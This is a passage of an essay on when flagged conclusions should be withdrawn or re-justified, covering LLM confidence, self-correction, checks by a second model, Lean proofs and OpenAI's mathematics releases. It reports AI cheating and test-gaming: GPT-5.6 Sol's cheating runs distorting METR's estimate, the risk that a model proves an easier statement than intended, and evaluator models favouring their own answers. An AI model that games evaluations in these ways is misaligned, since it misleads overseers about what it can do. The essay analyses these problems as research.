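Other experiments, including the one on contrary advice mentioned earlier, tested what models do use. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy. Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. When its first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below a certain threshold. That threshold was 0.77 when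 the adviser's stated accuracy was 50 per cent, 0.92 at 60 per cent and 0.96 at 70 per cent.

An adviser who is right half the time provides no information on a question with two options. The model also switched some answers without any advice, but it clearly gave contrary advice too much weight. On average, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem warrants, whereas advice that agreed with it had about the right effect. So this model has an internal signal that helps determine which answers it keeps, but it would still give up many good conclusions after a worthless warning.

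A later study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), changed the signal directly in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model factual questions with four possible answers and the option to abstain, then added patterns associated with high or low confidence to its internal activity. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0 per cent when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

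This is good evidence that confidence affects behaviour, but the model's confidence wasn't a very accurate signal of correctness. When the model went from answering a third of the questions to answering nearly all of them, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it was right on about half of the extra questions, so it had been withholding nearly as many right answers as wrong ones when its confidence was low. The researchers also found no further information about correctness in the model's internal state that helped predict when it would abstain.

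One of their results complicates Agolli's account. They separately asked four models how likely their answers were to be correct. These stated ratings were only moderately correlated with the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, and were a poorer guide to correctness. But the ratings still helped to predict abstention after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. So in these models, the assessment and the process that decides whether to answer seem to share some but not all of their information.

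Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a much weaker connection. They told models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining scored zero. A model should then answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), or about 91 per cent when λ is 10. The models still answered nearly every question when λ was 100, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference.

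The researchers then applied the rule themselves, discarding answers when the model's stated confidence was too low. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.52 to −0.17, and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to −0.004. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for never answering. When mistakes are penalized this heavily and stated confidence is this unreliable, withdrawing every answer is the better policy.

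The two 2026 studies may differ partly because the researchers worded their prompts differently. The wording that made GPT-4o abstain when its confidence was below a given level had little effect on Gemma 3 27B until Kumaran and colleagues rephrased it. A developer who wants an agent to withdraw doubtful conclusions therefore has to test whether it does, and may need to enforce the rule outside the model.

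### Asking a model to think again

The easiest response to a flag is to ask the model to review its answer, but early results were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to look for problems in their own answers and try again, without any new information. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent. It rose to 97.5 per cent when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which suggests that the model could fix some of its errors but failed to identify which answers needed fixing.

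Challenging a model has a similar effect. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models by following their answers with challenges such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46 per cent of their answers, and accuracy dropped by 17 per cent on average. Yet every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3 per cent of its wrong answers and 10.4 per cent of its right ones.

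GPT-4 lost accuracy anyway because 88.4 per cent of its original answers were right. At those rates, it would change about 92 right answers and 35 wrong ones in every 1,000, so its accuracy would fall even if all 35 became right. But about 28 per cent of the answers it changed were originally wrong, compared with 12 per cent of all its answers. A change was therefore a fairly good reason to check an answer but a bad reason to replace it, much like the self-assessment's rejections in Agolli's example.

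Results for newer models vary widely. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Saadat and Nemzer of the company TELUS Digital asked models "Are you sure?" after each of 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 right answers to 174 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 131 to 132, but GPT-5.2 fell from 133 to 67. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally accurate before the challenge, so accuracy alone doesn't show how well a model will respond to being challenged.

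Small models still respond badly to pushback. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of cases when a user pushed back. When they started with a wrong answer, pushback led them to the right one in only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of cases. More capable models aren't necessarily better at correcting themselves, though. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors are harder to fix.

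In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models that don't reason at length before answering reviewed their own solutions to materials science problems, making 342 answers worse and 233 better. The most common reason a right answer became wrong, accounting for 69.6 per cent of cases, was that the model found an error that wasn't there. The damage was greatest on easy questions, where the models had more right answers to begin with.

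A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to which answers to withdraw. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' written solutions to school mathematics problems. Models in the R1 family still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases without correcting the error in the text, and they corrected it openly in fewer than 6 per cent. Withdrawing answers because of the visible error would lose all those right answers. The result suggests that models can use information that doesn't appear in their written reasoning, as Agolli's argument requires, although a right answer doesn't show that the hidden process was sound.

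### METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had to decide how to treat runs flagged because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
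|---|---|
| count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| leave them out | 71 hours |
| count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Suppose someone concluded from each apparent success that the model could do the task. Counting the cheating runs as successes keeps the conclusions drawn from them, while leaving those runs out withdraws those conclusions. Counting the runs as failures goes further than withdrawal, because it treats cheating as if it showed that the model *couldn't* do the task.

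The right treatment depends on the question. If a company wants to know how often the model will finish such work in the intended way, a cheating run counts as a failure. If it wants to know what the model could do without cheating, a cheating run provides little evidence either way. Leaving these runs out will make the model look too capable if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do.

METR said its June figures were not robust, and it had already said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Because the range is so wide, publishing all three figures is much more informative than choosing one. Rerunning the same tasks without the opportunities to cheat would be better still, though more expensive.

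### Belief, report and action

The developer should first decide what to believe about the invoice, because that depends on the evidence and not on the consequences of a mistake. She should stop believing outright that the company paid twice, but she can keep the 55 per cent estimate and treat the invoice as a lead.

Next she should decide whether to check it. Suppose the invoice is for £1,000, a check costs £20, and wrongly demanding a refund would cost the company £2,000 in time and goodwill. Demanding the refund without checking would lose £350 on average (0.55 × 1,000 − 0.45 × 2,000). Checking first, and demanding the refund only if the company did pay twice, would gain £530 on average. If the invoice were for £30, the expected refund would be less than the cost of the check, and she should drop the matter.

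*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) lists considerations that apply to this choice, including how reliable the source is, what resources checks require and how much they cover, and whether a check can still change what happens. For example, if the accountant is sending her letter to the supplier tomorrow and the check takes a week, the developer has to ask her to wait, or the result will come too late.

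The report should reflect the current evidence. Until the check is finished, the developer can tell the accountant that two entries share an identifier, that 55 per cent of such matches have turned out to be double payments, and that nobody has checked this one. She also needs to give this update to everyone who received the original report, since deleting the conclusion from the agent's files won't change what they already believe.

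Action comes last in the invoice case because a mistaken demand is expensive and waiting costs little. When waiting is dangerous, it can make sense to act before anyone is justified in believing the conclusion. In Agolli's software library case, suppose the warning leaves only a 10 per cent chance that an attacker could exploit the function. If switching the function off for a day costs £500 and leaving a real weakness open for that day would cost £100,000 on average, the maintainers should switch it off while they check. They should describe this as a precaution, because they are not yet justified in saying that the function is unsafe.

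## Re-establishing the conclusion without the flagged pattern

A conclusion that has lost its justification can regain it on new grounds. Suppose the developer asks a bookkeeper to look for the second payment in the bank's records. This check confirms 95 per cent of true "paid twice" conclusions and 10 per cent of false ones, perhaps because the company sometimes pays a supplier the same amount for two different jobs. The developer starts from 0.55, so if the check confirms the conclusion, its probability becomes

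*0.55 × 0.95 ÷ (0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.10) ≈ 0.92*

If the check fails to confirm the conclusion, the probability falls to about 0.06. The agent's overall success rate was also 92 per cent, so the developer had good reason to trust its reports before she drew her sample.

The bank check achieves this only in combination with the matching identifiers. About 5 per cent of all pairs of entries are real duplicates, so the same check on a random pair would raise the chance to one in three. The developer also uses the match differently from the agent. The agent went straight from a match to "paid twice", which is the pattern she flagged, whereas she goes from a match to "55 per cent likely", which her sample supports. Her new belief therefore doesn't rest only on the flagged pattern. The agent's original belief still does, unless the agent learns about the check and relies on it.

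### Checks that share the fault

Now suppose the developer just reruns the audit, and the agent again concludes that the company paid twice. The identifiers match whether or not it did, so the agent agrees with its first answer equally often in both cases, say 96 per cent of the time:

*0.55 × 0.96 ÷ (0.55 × 0.96 + 0.45 × 0.96) = 0.55*

The 0.96 cancels out on every rerun, so the probability stays at 0.55 even after a hundred agreeing reruns. A check's value depends on how much more often it confirms true conclusions than false ones. That ratio is 9.5 for the bank check and 1 for the rerun.

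A check is independent of a flagged pattern if whatever makes the pattern go wrong doesn't also make the check go wrong. The bank check must therefore confirm only 10 per cent of the false conclusions that this pattern produces, not just 10 per cent of false conclusions in general. If the bookkeeper searches the bank's records for the invoice's identifier, she may find two payments because two different invoices share it. Her method might confirm 90 per cent of false conclusions like this one, and then her confirmation would raise the probability only from 0.55 to 0.56. A check can therefore use another institution's records and still not be independent. The agent itself could do a useful check by comparing dates and amounts with the identifiers hidden.

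Bootstrapping has the same flaw, since it uses the source to check the source's own record. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, adds that if there was already some reason to trust the source, all the justification comes from that reason rather than from the circular argument.

Barnett imagines an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight. The stranger says yes, but a knave would say the same. Barnett thinks the problem extends to questions that aren't about the stranger, because Raymond has no more reason to trust his answers to those. If Barnett is right, a developer who doubts a model gains little by asking it about another subject instead of its own reliability.

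### Models checking models

Developers often ask a second model to check the first, but this works less well when the two make related mistakes, as they often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

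A model may also favour its own work. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answer was right. Much of the preference was deserved, because stronger models gave better answers and were also better judges. But the bias persisted when a model's own answer was wrong, and in those cases it was greater in stronger models. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

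It is easy to underestimate how much shared errors weaken a second check. Suppose the second check, like the first, confirms 95 per cent of true conclusions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, a second confirmation raises the probability from 0.92 to 0.99. If it wrongly confirms half of the false conclusions that got past the first check, the probability rises only to 0.96. So the developer needs to know how often the second check repeats the first one's mistakes, which she can't learn from its average error rate.

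### What a formal proof guarantees

Mathematical proofs can be checked with Lean, whose errors have very little to do with how a model reasons. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A model may miss a gap in a fluent argument, but fluency doesn't affect the kernel's check. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, then, barring a software bug, the statement written in Lean follows from the axioms used.

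The proof must be complete because Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets an author leave a step unproved, and authors can also add their own axioms. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using dedicated tools to verify the AI-written proofs against them. This stops a model from proving something easier without anyone noticing, and it leaves people less to read. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a repository where checking the translation means reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

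Somebody has to read the formal statements, because Lean can't check whether they mean what their author intended. A programmer could define "paid twice" in Lean as "two ledger entries share an identifier". Lean would then accept a valid proof that the company paid the invoice twice, even though the definition itself contains the flagged pattern.

Even when the statement is right, a formal proof may not show that the earlier reasoning was sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a bad proof. The theorem is that *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and the proof wrongly factorised the expression as *(x − 1)(x + 1)²*. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently corrected the factorisation to *(x − 1)²(x + 1)* and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who had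 believed the theorem because of the bad proof now has excellent grounds for believing it, but the original argument is still wrong.

Something similar seems to have happened with a much larger result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and published Lean code alongside the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found that the code doesn't match the paper. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than appear in the result. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker claim. Elsewhere both the bound and the argument for it differ. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

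According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the main theorem is well supported. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate can rely only on the paper, and the Lean code won't resolve a serious doubt about the paper's reasoning.

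A dispute over another OpenAI announcement is about which statement was proved. On 26 October the company said that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the critic Peter Woit points out that the official description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence unless further properties are also proved. He says OpenAI proved exactly this weak kind. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he says the physicists who assessed the work mainly checked that the Lean code matched OpenAI's claims in ordinary language. That check is necessary, but if Woit is right, both the code and the claims could be correct without settling the official question.

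### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI acknowledged some results without a Lean version could contain errors. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

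The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts did. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals.

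Those three withdrawals are evidence of only one mistake, because the two later papers inherited it. We know which construction contains the sign error, so it gives little reason to doubt a manuscript that doesn't use that construction. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up about 2 per cent of the release, but that isn't an error rate, since nobody has examined all the others closely.

So the descent principle isn't yet a reason to distrust the unformalised results as a group. A warning that some of them may be wrong is a weak reason to distrust any particular one, but a reader who has only the manuscript may not have had much justification for believing that result in the first place. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Fixable results include those that are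 true even though their original proofs fail, and these need new grounds, as the invoice conclusion did.

Checking by hand is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. If experts checked a random sample of the unformalised manuscripts, as the developer did with her 200 conclusions, readers would know much better how far to trust the rest.

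Asking another model is quicker but less informative. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the high-profile results, called it "a serious hallucination". This verdict is hard to weigh without knowing how often the model rejects correct papers of this difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* takes the cautious view that AI evaluations of advanced written mathematics aren't accurate enough to rely on, so its collection of unsolved problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify automatically.

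### Patterns that every check has to use

The developer can test the identifier pattern because the bank's records don't depend on it. Other patterns are so basic that any check on them would have to use them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives Alston's example of sense perception. To show that perception is reliable, someone could collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many are true, but checking them requires more perception. Thomas Reid compared this to judging a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest.

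Nothing in this argument assumes its conclusion as a premise, so it isn't circular in the ordinary sense. Philosophers call an argument rule-circular if it defends a rule of inference by using that same rule. Induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, is the classic case:

- *Induction has worked well so far, so it will go on working.*

This is itself an induction. Now imagine someone with the opposite rule, who expects whatever has happened so far to stop happening. This person has a matching argument:

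- *My rule has failed so far, so it will work from now on.*

Each argument is good by the standards of the rule it defends. Deduction has the same difficulty, because any proof that a deductive rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion has to use deductive steps.

Alston nevertheless thought that a circular argument could justify its conclusion, as long as the source really was reliable and people didn't first need to be justified in believing that it was. He admitted that this offers "a stone instead of bread", since a crystal-ball gazer can also say that *if* crystal balls are reliable, their record will show it. Richard Fumerton finds the circularity so plainly unacceptable that he considers it a powerful reason to reject theories that permit it, such as reliabilism.

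There is less dispute about using a source to defend its own reliability once someone has flagged it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers one explanation, that circular arguments can't remove a reason for distrust. If people have reason to think a source is unreliable, that reason counts against everything they believe because of that source, including any premises they take from it to defend its reliability. A philosopher could agree with Alston about unchallenged sources and still refuse to rely on a flagged source to establish its own reliability.

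If people rejected *every* circular argument, they would have to vouch for each source with another one and would eventually run out of sources. Some philosophers reply that people know certain sources are reliable without inferring it from anything, or are entitled to assume it without evidence. According to the encyclopedia, both replies are problematic and there is no completely satisfactory solution.

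Flags on AI models seldom cast doubt on deduction or induction itself. A developer who reports that a model is bad at deduction usually means that it misapplies good rules, for example by losing track of a condition in a long proof. Lean applies deductive rules too, but without the model's slips, so it can check the model's use of the rules, though not the rules themselves. Likewise, the developer's sample of 200 conclusions is inductive evidence, and using such a sample to show that a model generalises too hastily would cast no doubt on induction.

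### Doubting all of one's reasoning

Suppose a doctor with an excellent record tells a patient that a drug has disrupted all her reasoning, of every kind. Some philosophers hold that nobody could rationally sustain so broad a doubt. With the descent principle as a premise, the argument would run:

1. The patient's doubt rests only on her inference from what the doctor said.
2. If the doubt is justified, she has good reason to distrust all her reasoning, including that inference.
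3. By the descent principle, the doubt is then unjustified.
4. So the doubt can't be justified.

This doesn't show that her reasoning works. The drug may well have ruined it, and the argument shows at most that she can't be justified in believing so on these grounds. (Elga's exemption for fundamental rules also limits self-distrust, but it concerns what a rule can recommend about itself.)

The usual reply is that doubt comes in degrees. The patient doesn't have to choose between trusting her reasoning completely and dismissing it, and she might settle somewhere in between. As a toy model, suppose she was 90 per cent confident in her reasoning before the doctor spoke, and that the doctor's statement would lower this to 20 per cent if she could fully trust her inference from it. To the extent that she can't trust the inference, she has no reason to move from 90. If *r* is her final confidence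 in her reasoning, then

*r = 0.2r + 0.9(1 − r), which gives r ≈ 0.53*

At 53 per cent, her doubt weakens the argument for doubting just enough that the argument supports exactly that much doubt. She can stay there without going back and forth. The calculation is itself a piece of reasoning, so she should have some doubt about the 53 per cent too, but a rough level of doubt could still be stable.

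The reply makes universal doubt coherent as a level of confidence, but it doesn't help the descent principle, under which a belief is either justified or unjustified. If 53 per cent confidence in all her reasoning is good reason to distrust it, the principle makes every belief that rests on her reasoning unjustified. That includes her belief that the doctor gave her a reason for doubt, so the loop starts again. A defender could limit the principle to flags that leave enough reasoning unchallenged to assess the flag. The developer's flag on the invoice agent easily meets that condition, because she compared the agent's conclusions with the bank's records using her own reasoning, which nobody has flagged.
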